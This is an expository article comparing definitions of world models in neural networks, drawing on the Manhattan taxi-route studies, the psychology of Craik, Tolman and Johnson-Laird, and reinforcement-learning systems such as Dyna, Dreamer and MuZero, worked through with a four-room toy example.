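# What counts as a world model in a neural network: rival definitions and how to judge a claim

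## The claim to be judged, and the background it needs

In research on neural networks, a world model is an internal representation of some part of the world that a system can use to interpret its inputs, predict what comes next or choose what to do. Researchers roughly agree on this definition but add different conditions to it, so they can reach opposite verdicts on the same network. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained a network on routes through Manhattan and judged it "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the released copy of that network and found a "highly faithful internal map" of the same streets.

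The first team judged the directions the network produced, and the second looked mainly at the numbers inside it. The debate over large language models involves the same kind of disagreement. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that a network trained to predict text learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell contrasts his view with that of the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati, who credit much of these systems' success to approximate retrieval from memorised text. She also cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

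### Networks, tokens and latent states

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives and outputs new ones, called activations. The parameters stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input. The taxi network has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and each layer produces 1,600 activations for every item of the input, or 76,800 per item in total. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers. When researchers speak of something "inside" a network, they usually mean a pattern in them.

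The input is made up of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed list. A language model's tokens are words or pieces of words. The taxi network's tokens are intersection codes, eight compass directions and an end marker, so a ride is written as an origin, a destination and then directions such as N, NW, NE, E.

Such networks learn by predicting the next token. The network receives the beginning *s* of a sequence and returns, for each token *a* on the list, a probability *m*(*a* | *s*) that *a* comes next. The usual training procedure then computes a loss, −log *m*(*a* | *s*), for the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero if the network gave that token a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability nears 0. After each batch of examples, the procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The taxi network processed about 4.7 billion tokens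 in this way and was never given a map.

It is a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-4 and most other language models. When a transformer computes the activations for one token, it can draw on the activations of all the tokens before it. Older recurrent networks pass a single running summary from each token to the next, so a researcher who wants to know what such a network has kept track of can start with that summary. A transformer has no single summary, so if it keeps a record of the current state, a researcher has to search for that record among the activations.

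A network might keep a record of the latent state, which is the condition of the world that produced the data but is not given in the data. For example, a list of a taxi's turns names only the first street corner, but the taxi was at a particular corner at each step, and that corner determined which turns could follow. Most disputes about world models in trained networks are about whether a network can infer the latent state as a result of learning to predict tokens and, if so, what it can do with that state.

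### Four rooms in a row

A much smaller world makes these ideas easier to check. Four rooms, A, B, C and D, stand in a row. A walker starts in A and moves left (L) or right (R). Walls at the two ends rule out L in A and R in D.

| Room | Legal moves | L leads to | R leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | R | (illegal) | B |
| B | L, R | A | C |
| C | L, R | B | D |
| D | L | C | (illegal) |

The rooms are the states and the last two columns are the transitions. A world with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them is a finite automaton. The network gets strings of moves, such as R or RRL, but never the name of a room, and has to predict the next legal move. The room is the latent state, which anyone who knows the layout can work out from the moves. R ends in B, RR in C, and RRL in B again.

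Suppose the walker tosses a fair coin whenever both moves are open. A perfect predictor then gives R probability 1 in A, gives each move probability one half in B and in C, and gives L probability 1 in D. The correct predictions in B and C are the same, but they differ after another R, which takes the walker from B to C, where both moves are open, and from C to D, where only L is. A predictor that treats B and C as one state, and remembers only that state, therefore cannot predict the next move correctly after both RR and RRR.

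It can still look very good. The rule "predict the reverse of the last move, and R at the start" always names a legal move, because the walker can always go back the way it came, and it needs only the last token. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran experiments on nearly the same world, a line of two to five positions with a third move that means "stay". With five positions, the top prediction of every network they trained was legal 100 percent of the time. A rule that always answers "stay" would do equally well. When they trained the networks further on small new tasks about the positions, many of the answers differed between strings that end in the same place, and the networks tended not to distinguish between positions that allow the same moves, as B and C do here.

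A network could also score well by memorising the answers, without any grasp of the rooms. Exactly 231 legal strings have between one and ten moves, so a table with 231 rows could hold the right answer for each. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a program that plays noughts and crosses without error by looking up every position in a table. They think it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game. A table soon becomes impossible as the strings get longer, though. There are more than 10²⁰ legal strings of 100 moves, so a network that handles those must be doing something other than looking them up.

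The coin-tossing walker follows a policy, which is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on its observations and goals. The layout of the rooms determines which moves are possible, and the policy chooses among them. A different walker might repeatedly walk to the far wall and back. Its strings would all repeat RRRLLL, and a network trained on them could predict them perfectly by repeating those six tokens. The rooms also allow the string RLRL, but it would be out of distribution for that network, meaning unlike its training data, whereas RRRLLL would be in distribution.

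Much of the evidence in this field comes from testing networks out of distribution, because such tests reveal when a network relies on a shortcut. Mitchell gives the example of a network trained to label photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the photograph included a ruler, because rulers had appeared more often with malignant lesions in its training photographs.

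A failure of this kind can have more than one explanation, however. The taxi network's training rides began a median of 9 moves from their destination, while the rides Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct its implied street map began a median of 32 moves away. Beckmann and colleagues trace the network's errors to situations that training rarely covered, in which it loses track of its position on a map it does have. The same question would arise with the four rooms if a network went wrong only after 90 moves, because it might have no record of the room or it might have one that becomes less precise.

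### Five rival criteria

The literature offers at least five conditions that might earn a network the title. Applied to the four rooms, they run as follows.

- Decodable state: a simple function can read the current room off the network's activations.
- Causal use: if a researcher overwrites the activations' trace of room B with that of room D, the network stops predicting R.
- Coherence over sequences: the network treats RRL and RLR alike, since both end in B, and treats R and RR differently.
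- Prediction under change: the network gives right answers about altered or untried situations, such as a new wall between B and C.
- Inference from competence: an agent reaches whatever room it has as its goal so reliably that it must, by a mathematical argument, carry a model of the rooms.

The first two need access to the network's internals. Li and colleagues define a world model by decodable state, with causal use as a further condition, and deliberately leave out the ability to simulate the results of actions. Vafa and colleagues proposed coherence in 2024 as a test that needs only outputs. Prediction under change covers several tests, including Vafa and colleagues' 2025 experiments on new tasks. Inference from competence goes back at least to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who in 1970 proved a theorem about systems that regulate some part of the world. They read it as showing that the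 simplest successful regulator must be a model of what it regulates. Li and colleagues doubt that the theorem's premises hold for neural networks in real settings.

A system can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The table of 231 rows is perfectly coherent up to ten moves but does not cover the effect of a new wall. A probe, the simple function that researchers train to read activations, may detect information about the room that the network doesn't use in its predictions. If Beckmann and colleagues are right, the taxi network passes the first two tests, but its outputs do poorly on part of the third.

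### The order of the job

Before judging a claim that a network has a world model, it helps to settle what the term means. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it has no universally accepted definition. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, it normally means a learned transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, together with a reward predictor. People now also use the term for video generators that do not model actions, and for the internal representations of language models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) instead distinguishes models for understanding the present situation from models for predicting what comes next, and treats the two categories as overlapping.

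Jacob Andreas of MIT, whose scheme Mitchell relays, grades models by the questions they can be used to answer. For the four rooms, the lowest grade would be the table of memorised strings. Next would come a floor plan, then a floor plan with a counter that moves along it (Andreas's own example is an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets), and finally a simulator that could also compute what happens if somebody bricks up a door. A claim that a network has a world model may be true if it means a floor plan but false if it means a simulator.

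Anyone claiming that a network has a world model needs to specify which world they mean, as well as which sense of "world model". If the walker in room B goes right two times in three, a good predictor will give R a probability of two thirds, but that number reflects the walker's habit and can't be learned by studying the rooms. A network could model the habit correctly but the layout incorrectly, or the reverse. For language models, the corresponding choice is between the things people write about and the people who write.

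The tests come only after this, and the claimed sense of "world model" determines which ones count. If the claimant means a transition model, a probe that reads off the current room is not enough, because it doesn't test whether the network can tell where R leads. The verdict should then name the test, the conditions under which the network passed or failed it, and what kind of disagreement remains. The two parties may expect different results from some experiment, or they may expect the same results and only use the term differently. Li and colleagues report "heated conversations" in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

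### Who has to judge, and what they can get wrong

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, make these judgements as part of their work. They can wrongly take a successful probe as proof that the network uses what the probe reads. They can also make the opposite error and take bad directions as proof that there is no map, which is the error Beckmann and colleagues find in the 2024 verdict.

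*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how lifelike its video frames are, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether it improves performance on a task. Two papers can therefore both report strong progress on "world models" without having measured anything in common. A reviewer who relies on the label may accept a claim about planning based on evidence about picture quality.

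Readers of laboratory and university announcements have the least evidence to judge a claim by. A phrase like Sutskever's "usable representation" suggests something near the top of Andreas's scale, and a reader may not notice when the evidence behind it is a probe that found a map. Sceptical announcements mislead too. MIT's news article on the 2024 results, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world* (2024), has a headline about generative AI in general, but its evidence comes from taxi routes and Othello games. The article reports that a transformer can predict valid Connect 4 moves nearly every time without understanding the rules, but the paper's example was an imaginary predictor that gives each of the seven columns the same chance whatever has happened in the game. The article also reports that closing 1 percent of the streets cut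 accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67. In the paper, accuracy fell by about that much for the networks trained on shortest or near-shortest routes, while the random-walk network, the one with the two verdicts, stayed at 99 percent or better.

Quanta Magazine later described the networks as a "Manhattan-navigating LLM" (large language model), though they were trained only on intersections and compass directions. A reader who knows only the 2026 paper could overstate things in the other direction, because the faithful map appeared in networks trained on random walks, and the same methods found far less of it in the two trained on efficient routes.

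## Claims in the psychological sense: small-scale models, cognitive maps and mental models

Researchers who look for world models in networks often trace the idea back to psychology. Li and colleagues begin their review of earlier usage with the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, go on to cells in rats' brains that respond to the animal's position, and identify the common theme as "a function from neural activity to some aspect of the real world". A successful probe is a function of that kind. Craik and later psychologists set further requirements, mostly about what an animal or a person can do with the model.

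### Craik's small-scale model

An engineer can find out whether a bridge will bear a train by building it and sending a train across, or by working it out beforehand. *The Nature of Explanation* (Craik, 1943) divides the second method into three steps. Translation turns things in the world, such as the length of a girder, into words, numbers or other symbols. Reasoning derives new symbols from those. Retranslation relates the new symbols back to the world, as when the engineer builds to the design or recognises that a prediction has come true. By reasoning with symbols, the engineer reaches much the same answer as he would by testing a real bridge.

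Machines can do this too. Craik's example is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys on levers add up oscillations of different frequencies so that the sum rises and falls with the water at a given place. Though it looks nothing like the sea, it is a model because it has "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates", by which Craik means that it works in the same way "in the aspects under consideration at any moment".

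In the world of four rooms, a paper strip with four squares and a counter has the right relation-structure, because moving the counter one square along corresponds to the move R makes between rooms. A network with four patterns of activations, one per room, would have this structure only if its computation on reading R also turned the pattern for B into the pattern for C, and the pattern for C into the pattern for D.

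Craik hypothesizes that the senses translate events into neural patterns, the patterns interact, and the result drives the muscles. In his account, an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out several courses of action, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. He compares this to how the designers of the liner Queen Mary tested a model in a tank because that was cheaper than building full-size ships to test.

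So Craik requires both structure and use. If the structure also drives behaviour, it is an early version of today's criteria of decodable state and causal use, and trying out alternatives is an early version of prediction under change. His warning that a symbol is liable to mislead if it stands for two distinct types of thing is an early version of coherence. A predictor that uses one pattern for rooms B and C has that fault.

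Shared structure would be a very weak condition if the system didn't also have to use it. Craik notes that a pool emptying parallels an electrified cat's fur discharging, but nobody would say that the pool contains a model of the cat. Philosophers have since worked out stricter theories of structural correspondence. Craik also accepts that every model breaks down somewhere, because it is a different thing from what it imitates. One wrong prediction therefore doesn't refute the claim that a network has a model in his sense, but whoever makes the claim has to say which aspects of the world the model is meant to get right.

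*The Nature of Explanation* offers little evidence about brains, and Craik calls the physiological support "scanty". Later writers have mostly adopted its framework. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a study of mental representation, draws three ideas from Craik: that models share structure with their targets, that their main function is prediction, and that the brain is a regulator. The third idea recalls Conant and Ashby's theorem.

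### Tolman's rats

The American psychologist Edward Tolman applied a similar idea to animal behaviour in "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948). He used several kinds of experiment to argue against the view, held by many behaviourists of his day, that a rat learns a maze as a chain of responses to stimuli, each link strengthened by reward. Two of these kinds are the most relevant here.

Tolman's evidence for cognitive maps included latent learning. Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats once a day through a maze of six units, each with a blind alley. Some found food at the end from the first day, while others found none there until the third or seventh day. The rats without food in the maze kept entering blind alleys, but once they had found food, their errors fell almost at once to about the level of the rats that had been fed there from the start. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the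 layout without showing it. Testing a network only by its outputs can likewise miss things it has learned but has so far had no reason to use.

The other was the short-cut experiment of 1946, which Tolman ran with Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) describes the design. Fifty-six rats learned to cross a round table and follow a winding runway to food, with a lamp behind the food as the only light in the room. After each rat had made five complete runs, the experimenters blocked the familiar route and attached 18 new paths to the table, fanning out like the rays of the sun. Path 6 led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36 percent) took path 6, and 9 took the next most popular path.

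Tolman distinguished narrow, strip-like maps from broad, comprehensive ones. A strip map records one route from a start to a goal, so it is useless once somebody blocks the route or moves the start. A broad map also covers the surroundings, so an animal that has one can still find its way. To have a map in Tolman's stronger sense, a system must be able to reroute, including along paths it has never taken. This requirement anticipates coherence and prediction under change, and Vafa and colleagues tested the taxi network in a similar way by closing streets.

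### Simpler explanations of the short-cut

The short-cut result has rarely been replicated. Duvelle and Grieves collected 47 experiments that used versions of the maze, including the original, and subjects took the short-cut more often than chance in only 17 percent of them. In 32 percent they favoured a path right beside the blocked one, and in 26 percent they had no clear preference. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) describes a 1947 replication attempt that used nearly the same maze and procedure. No rat chose path 6, and 37.5 percent chose one of the two paths next to the blocked alley. Nine more training runs did not produce the short-cut in another group either.

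A rat that takes the short-cut may simply be walking towards the lamp, without having a map. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality for human volunteers. By Kim's account, 20 percent of them took path 6 when a light marked the goal, compared with 5 percent under even lighting. But in several replications with rats, the experimenters moved the lamp and the rats did not follow it, so the lamp alone probably doesn't explain why 19 of Tolman's rats took the short-cut. Duvelle and Grieves list other oddities of the 1946 study, such as scoring rules that left out six paths leading away from the food, and conclude that no single one explains the result.

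Another possibility is path integration, in which an animal adds up its own movements. A rat that has gone 3 metres north and 4 metres east can tell that the goal is 5 metres from the start in a straight line, and in which direction. For this it needs only two running totals, with no record of what lies between. A good short-cut would then show only that the rat tracks its position, not that it has a map. Duvelle and Grieves doubt that this explains the 1946 result, because errors in the totals should have sent many rats down the neighbouring paths, but Tolman's rats chose those less often than they would have by chance.

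Andrew Bennett's 1996 review, *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, found two main definitions. Tolman and his successors defined a cognitive map as a powerful memory of landmarks that allows novel short-cuts, while the other definition covers any representation of space. Bennett argued that nobody had conclusively shown an animal to have a map in Tolman's sense, because a simpler explanation was always available. Since then, as Kim reports, researchers have recorded bats flying home along what look like new straight lines, though the bats may have used a landmark that the researchers missed. Dhein (2023) found that the groups disputing whether insects have cognitive maps largely agree on what it would take for an insect to have one, so their dispute seems to be about more than definitions.

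Defenders of cognitive maps can reply that the maze was a poor test. Duvelle and Grieves themselves agree, and hold that the wider theory rests on other behavioural and neural evidence. They argue that a short-cut is evidence of a map only if it is new to the animal, but a new maze also makes a rat explore or take fright, so it may stop looking for food. A network tested out of distribution may likewise fail even though it has a map.

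Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman was continuing an argument among behaviourists in 1948, not abandoning behaviourism, and that later readers distort his article when they take it as an early theory of inner representations. On that reading, it is a mistake to cite Tolman for a map-like pattern found inside a network, because his evidence was about how rats behave.

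### Cells that track position

Neural evidence came later. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat hippocampus, now called place cells, that fire mainly when the animal is in a particular place. In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each of which fires at many places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. A researcher who records enough place cells can work out where the rat is, so place cells are a biological example of decodable state. Decoding the rat's position doesn't show whether the rat uses that state to choose a route.

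In one experiment with the sunburst maze, rats' internal sense of direction stayed accurate while they mostly chose the wrong path. Gary Muir and Jeffrey Taube recorded from head-direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way, while four rats went through 16 test sessions in a smaller version of the maze. Duvelle and Grieves report that the rats' first choice was the short-cut in only one session, below the 12.5 percent expected by chance, although the cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test. This resembles what Beckmann and colleagues say of the taxi network, though a sense of direction is much less than a street map. To Duvelle and Grieves's knowledge, nobody has recorded place cells in this maze, and they expect that the change of apparatus would make those cells rearrange their firing.

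### Johnson-Laird's mental models

The British psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird extended Craik's idea to language and logic in *Mental Models* (1983). He argued that to understand something is to have a working model of it in the mind, as a clock is a working model of the earth's rotation (the blog Farnam Street reprints the passage). In his account, someone who reads about a situation builds a model of it, then reasons by inspecting that model and looking for others that fit the description. A conclusion follows if it holds in every model and is possible if it holds in at least one.

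If the bank is to the left of both the library and the café, the library and the café could be in either order. A reader who pictures only the order bank, library, café may wrongly conclude that the library must be to the left of the café. Mental model theory predicts that people will make more mistakes on problems that need several models, because it is hard to keep them all in mind, and that the typical mistake will be a conclusion that holds in only some of the models.

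Later versions of the theory add that people represent what is true in each possibility and tend to leave out what is false. This predicts some striking errors. Suppose that exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

Johnson-Laird and Yevgeniya Goldvarg told people that only one of three statements about a hand of cards was true: it contains a king or an ace, or both; it contains a queen or an ace, or both; it contains a jack or a ten, or both. When asked whether the hand could contain an ace, almost everyone said yes. The correct answer is no, because an ace would make both of the first two statements true. People think of the king-or-ace statement being true, see the ace in it, and don't work out that an ace would also make the second statement true.

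The theory has had rivals from the start. Psychologists such as Lance Rips argued that people reason by applying formal rules to sentences, so a problem is hard when its proof is long. Both sides cited evidence about which problems people find hard, but problems that need more models can also have longer proofs, so this evidence may not distinguish the two theories.

A system has a mental model in Johnson-Laird's sense only if it can build more than one possibility from the same information and check a conclusion against each. Of the present-day criteria, prediction under change is closest to this requirement, especially for counterfactual questions. Correct answers to familiar puzzles would not show that a language model has this ability, and human-like mistakes might not either, because a network trained on human writing could learn people's errors from it.

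### Intelligence without a model

All of this assumes that intelligent behaviour needs an inner model, which Brooks (1991) denied in *Intelligence Without Representation*. He built mobile robots from separate layers that run in parallel, interact little, and each connect perception directly to action. One layer might keep the robot from hitting things while another makes it wander. No part of the robot represents the room, yet Brooks reports that his machines operated without supervision in ordinary offices. A robot that can look again has little need to remember, because it can use the world as its own model. Wang and Spelke (2002), in *Human spatial representation*, make a less sweeping claim about animals. They argue that people, like ants, navigate mainly by momentary representations centred on their own bodies, and that lasting internal maps matter much less than most psychologists suppose.

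Brooks gives good reason not to infer a model from competent behaviour alone, but his argument is weaker for tasks that concern something that cannot be observed. Craik's engineer, for example, cannot inspect a bridge that nobody has built. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made this reply in 1994, arguing that representation is useful for problems about things that are absent, merely possible or contrary to fact.

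A network that predicts moves through the four rooms falls between these cases. It can't look at the room, but a transformer can look back at the moves, so it could recompute the current room at every step instead of keeping a running record, much as Brooks's robots look again at their surroundings. It would still have a decodable state at the moment of prediction, but not a counter that moves along the floor plan.

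### What citing Craik commits a claimant to

Li and colleagues cite Craik, but a network that meets their definition has done only something like the step he calls translation. If interventions also succeed, it has done something like retranslation too. Neither result shows the step between them, in which one internal state leads to the next as one room leads to another.

In the four-room example, a claimant could show this by taking the network's internal pattern for room B, giving the network an R, and checking that the pattern for room C results, including after strings unlike any in training. If it does, the network is a model in the same sense as the tide predictor, because it imitates a process and yields predictions. That may be all the claimant means.

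Most people who cite Craik, though, quote his sentence about an organism that contains a model of its own possible actions and uses it to choose. With a tide predictor, the harbour master who reads it makes the choice. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, calls the question of what plays the user's part when the model is inside a brain or a machine a poorly understood puzzle. A network trained only to predict a coin-tossing walker has no goal and nothing to choose between, so it is a poor place to look for an answer. A better test would give a network a goal, such as reaching room D, and look for the patterns of the rooms ahead before its first move. If they appear, and erasing or altering them changes its route, then the network has tried out its moves before making them.

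## Claims in the sense of reinforcement learning: a learned transition model to plan with

The most exact of the rival definitions comes from reinforcement learning. At each step an agent in state *s* takes an action *a*. The environment then moves to a next state *s′* and returns a reward *r*, a number that measures success at the task. The outcome can be random, so a complete description of the environment is a probability distribution, *p*(*s′*, *r* | *s*, *a*), over next states and rewards for each state and action. A world model in this sense is a learned approximation of that distribution. An agent that cannot see the state also needs an observation model, *p*(*o* | *s*), which gives the probability of each observation *o* in each state.

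The 2026 survey *World Models* lists three properties that distinguish such a model from other predictors: its predictions depend on the action, it can run on its own output to produce a long trajectory (a rollout), and something uses the results to make decisions. *Agentic World Modeling* instead treats the policy and the reward as separate parts that use the world model, and it counts a weather emulator as a world model even if nobody plans with it.

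### Planning in the four rooms

Suppose the walker in the four rooms gets a reward of 1 for entering D, which ends the walk, and 0 for any other move. The table of rooms and moves serves as the transition model. For example, *p*(C, 0 | B, R) = 1, because going right from B always leads to C and gives a reward of 0.

A planner usually discounts later rewards, here by multiplying by 0.9 for each step of delay. It can then work backwards from the goal. Going right from C gives a reward of 1 immediately, so C is worth 1. Going right from B leads to C, so B is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and by the same reasoning A is worth 0.81. Going left from B leads to A and is worth only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the planner chooses R in B before the walker takes a step.

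If the goal moves to room A, the transitions stay the same and the planner only has to recalculate. If a wall blocks the way between B and C, two entries in the table change. An agent of the kind researchers call model-free, which had learned only to go right, would have to learn again from experience.

The walker can learn the probabilities by counting. If the door from B to C sticks and the walker gets through on eight of ten tries, the estimates are *p*(C, 0 | B, R) = 0.8 and *p*(B, 0 | B, R) = 0.2. A neural network trained to predict the walker's transitions learns roughly the same probabilities.

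Now suppose the walker wakes in an unknown room and can see only how many doors the room has. A and D have one door, while B and C have two. If the walker sees two doors, it gives B and C a probability of one half each. After a move to the right (with no sticking doors), the transition model turns these into one half each for C and D. If the walker then sees one door, the observation model rules out C, so the walker must be in D. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out this two-step method in general form. The walker's probabilities at each point are its belief state, and it plans from those because it cannot see which room it is in.

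### Practising inside the model

According to the survey, Jürgen Schmidhuber used the term in 1990 for an extra module beside a controller, trained to predict the next input from earlier inputs and actions. Richard Sutton's Dyna (1991) added learning from such a model to ordinary learning from real experience. After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its estimate of how good the action was and records in its model what the action led to. It then picks states and actions it has met before, looks up in the model what follows, and learns from these imagined steps the same way it learns from real ones.

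The four rooms illustrate the gain. Suppose the walker sets its estimate for each move to the reward plus 0.9 times the best estimate in the next room, with all estimates starting at zero. On a first trip from A to D, only the last move gets a value, because the earlier moves led to rooms where every estimate was still zero. A second trip gives R in B a value of 0.9, and a third gives R in A a value of 0.81. A Dyna agent can learn all three values after one trip by practising in its model. This matters when real steps are slow or dangerous, as they are for a robot.

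Neural networks made the idea work on video images. *World Models* (2018), by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, divides the agent into three parts. For a car-racing game, the vision part has about 4.3 million parameters and compresses each frame into a code of 32 numbers. The memory part, a recurrent network with about 422,000 parameters, uses that code and the action to predict a probability distribution over the next code. The controller has only 867 parameters and turns the code and the memory part's activations into steering, acceleration and braking.

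Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving and trained the vision and memory parts on them without rewards. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for controller parameters in the game itself. The agent averaged 906 ± 21 over 100 trials. A score of 900 counts as solving the game, and earlier deep reinforcement learning methods had scored 591 to 652. With the memory part disconnected, the average was 632 ± 251. The controller chose actions without simulating possible futures, by reacting to the memory part's activations, which already carried information about what was coming.

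The experiment with the second game, which is based on Doom, is closer to planning with a model. The agent dodges fireballs, and its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100. The memory part also learned to predict whether the agent would die, so it could simulate the game. The controller trained entirely inside this simulation, which Ha and Schmidhuber call a dream, and then played the real game. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the simulated futures are.

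| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A score of 750 solves the game, and an agent that moves at random gets 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller got a nearly perfect score in the simulation but did worse than a random agent in the real game. In some early runs, the controller found a way of moving that put out the simulated fireballs as they formed.

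A planner, or a policy in training, looks for whatever scores highest in the model, including actions that score well only because the model is wrong. In the four rooms, the walker never goes left from A, but the network still outputs a prediction for that move. If it happened to predict D, every plan from A would begin by walking into the wall. An equally large error that made the move look useless would do no harm.

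More randomness made the model harder to exploit, but only up to a point. A temperature of 1.15 scored best in the real game, so the learned model alone could not have identified the best setting. Other researchers keep imagined rollouts short, or estimate how uncertain the model is and account for that when planning.

### From Dreamer to Dreamer 4

PlaNet, a later system, also predicts in a compressed latent space, but its state has two components. One is a fixed function of the past and serves as memory, while the other is random and represents uncertain outcomes. PlaNet searches for a good sequence of actions at every step. Its successor, Dreamer, uses the same kind of model to train a policy, so it doesn't need to search when it acts. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes a closed loop in which real experience updates the model and the model's imagined rollouts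 train the policy. The loop is the same as Dyna's, except that neural networks replace the table.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) added Dreamer 4 to the series. Its task was to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The network first learned to predict the video from past frames and actions, then to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a particular tool. Finally, the policy practised inside the frozen model, starting from recorded situations. A learned value estimate stood in for rewards beyond the end of each imagined rollout.

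In 1,000 hour-long test episodes in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent, made an iron one in 29 percent, and found diamonds in 0.7 percent, or about seven episodes. An agent that Hafner and colleagues built by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, to copy human play made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent and got no further. Dreamer 4 also did better after practicing in its model than after its copying stage alone, with the largest gains on the hardest items.

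Hafner and colleagues also tested the model apart from the agent, by having a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. But the model's input covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed over time. The model simulates short stretches of Minecraft well, which was enough to train a better policy.

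### MuZero and models that picture nothing

MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, uses three learned functions to search several moves ahead. The first turns the agent's observations into an internal state. The second takes an internal state and an action and returns the next internal state and a predicted reward. The third takes an internal state and returns a value, which is the reward to expect from there on, and a policy, which suggests promising moves. No part of MuZero reconstructs what the agent sees.

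Training follows moves from actual play and adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards match the rewards received, the values match the eventual outcomes, and the policy matches the moves the search selected. Nothing in the training requires the internal state to resemble the board. According to the survey, this was enough for superhuman performance in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games.

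Christopher Grimm and colleagues named the underlying idea value equivalence in 2020. Roughly, a model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given value function *v*, if the expected value of *r* + 0.9 × *v*(*s′*) is the same under both for every state and action, where 0.9 is the discount used above. A planner that relies only on these expected values makes the same choices with the model as with the real environment.

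A false model can pass this test. Suppose a model of the four rooms is right about everything except going left from C. In the real rooms that move leads to B, which is worth 0.9. In the model it instead leads to A with probability 10/19 and leaves the walker in C with probability 9/19. The average value is (10 × 0.81 + 9 × 1) / 19 = 0.9, exactly as in the real rooms. A planner heading for D would therefore compute every value correctly and choose the right move in every room. If the goal changes to room B, the same model gives C a value of about 0.83, when the true value is 1.

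So a model can be useful for planning without resembling the world, though it may be useful only for the goal it was trained on. Training a model to resemble the world can also fail. The survey reports Ha and Schmidhuber's point that a vision component trained to reproduce images can capture fine detail that is irrelevant to the task and miss features that matter. However, Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), which introduces a Dreamer variant that doesn't reconstruct pixels, reports that earlier attempts of this kind consistently underperformed on hard benchmarks. Reconstructing the scene may help a network learn a good state even if the planner never needs the picture.

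### Models that nobody has to look for

Dreamer and MuZero each include a module built and trained to take a state and an action and return the next state, so researchers don't have to search the network for a world model. They can give the module any state and action and examine the result. Any dispute is about how accurate the predictions are, over how many steps and in which situations. Probes are still useful for finding out what the module's states contain.

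Dreamer 4 limits how information flows between its model and its policy. The tokens that carry the current task can attend to the other tokens, but not the reverse, so predictions about the game can depend on the player's actions but not directly on the task. Hafner and colleagues also excluded deliberately selected successes from the data for the prediction loss, to avoid making the model too optimistic.

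The taxi network has no such module. It predicts the next action from the previous ones, so Zhu would class it as a policy. If it also has a transition model, that model must be in how its activations change as it reads each move. The same holds for a model-free agent that learned only which moves lead to reward. Even if such an agent's competence implies that it has a model, this would not show where the model is.

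Zhu argues that predicting text about actions and their consequences can implicitly train a language model on transitions as well as policies. That makes a hidden transition model possible, but it is not evidence that a language model has one. Dreamer's success is not evidence of this either, because its designers built in its transition model. Transition models are also built into video simulators such as Genie and into joint-embedding architectures, which predict abstract states instead of images.

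### Agents that are given a model

An agent can also have a good model and use it poorly. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine vision-language models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families a world model as a tool. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, navigate a 3D scene, move objects with a robot arm and solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The "world model" for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment, in which an agent could try an action without consequences. Each agent played without knowing about the tool, with the option of using it, and with a requirement to use it.

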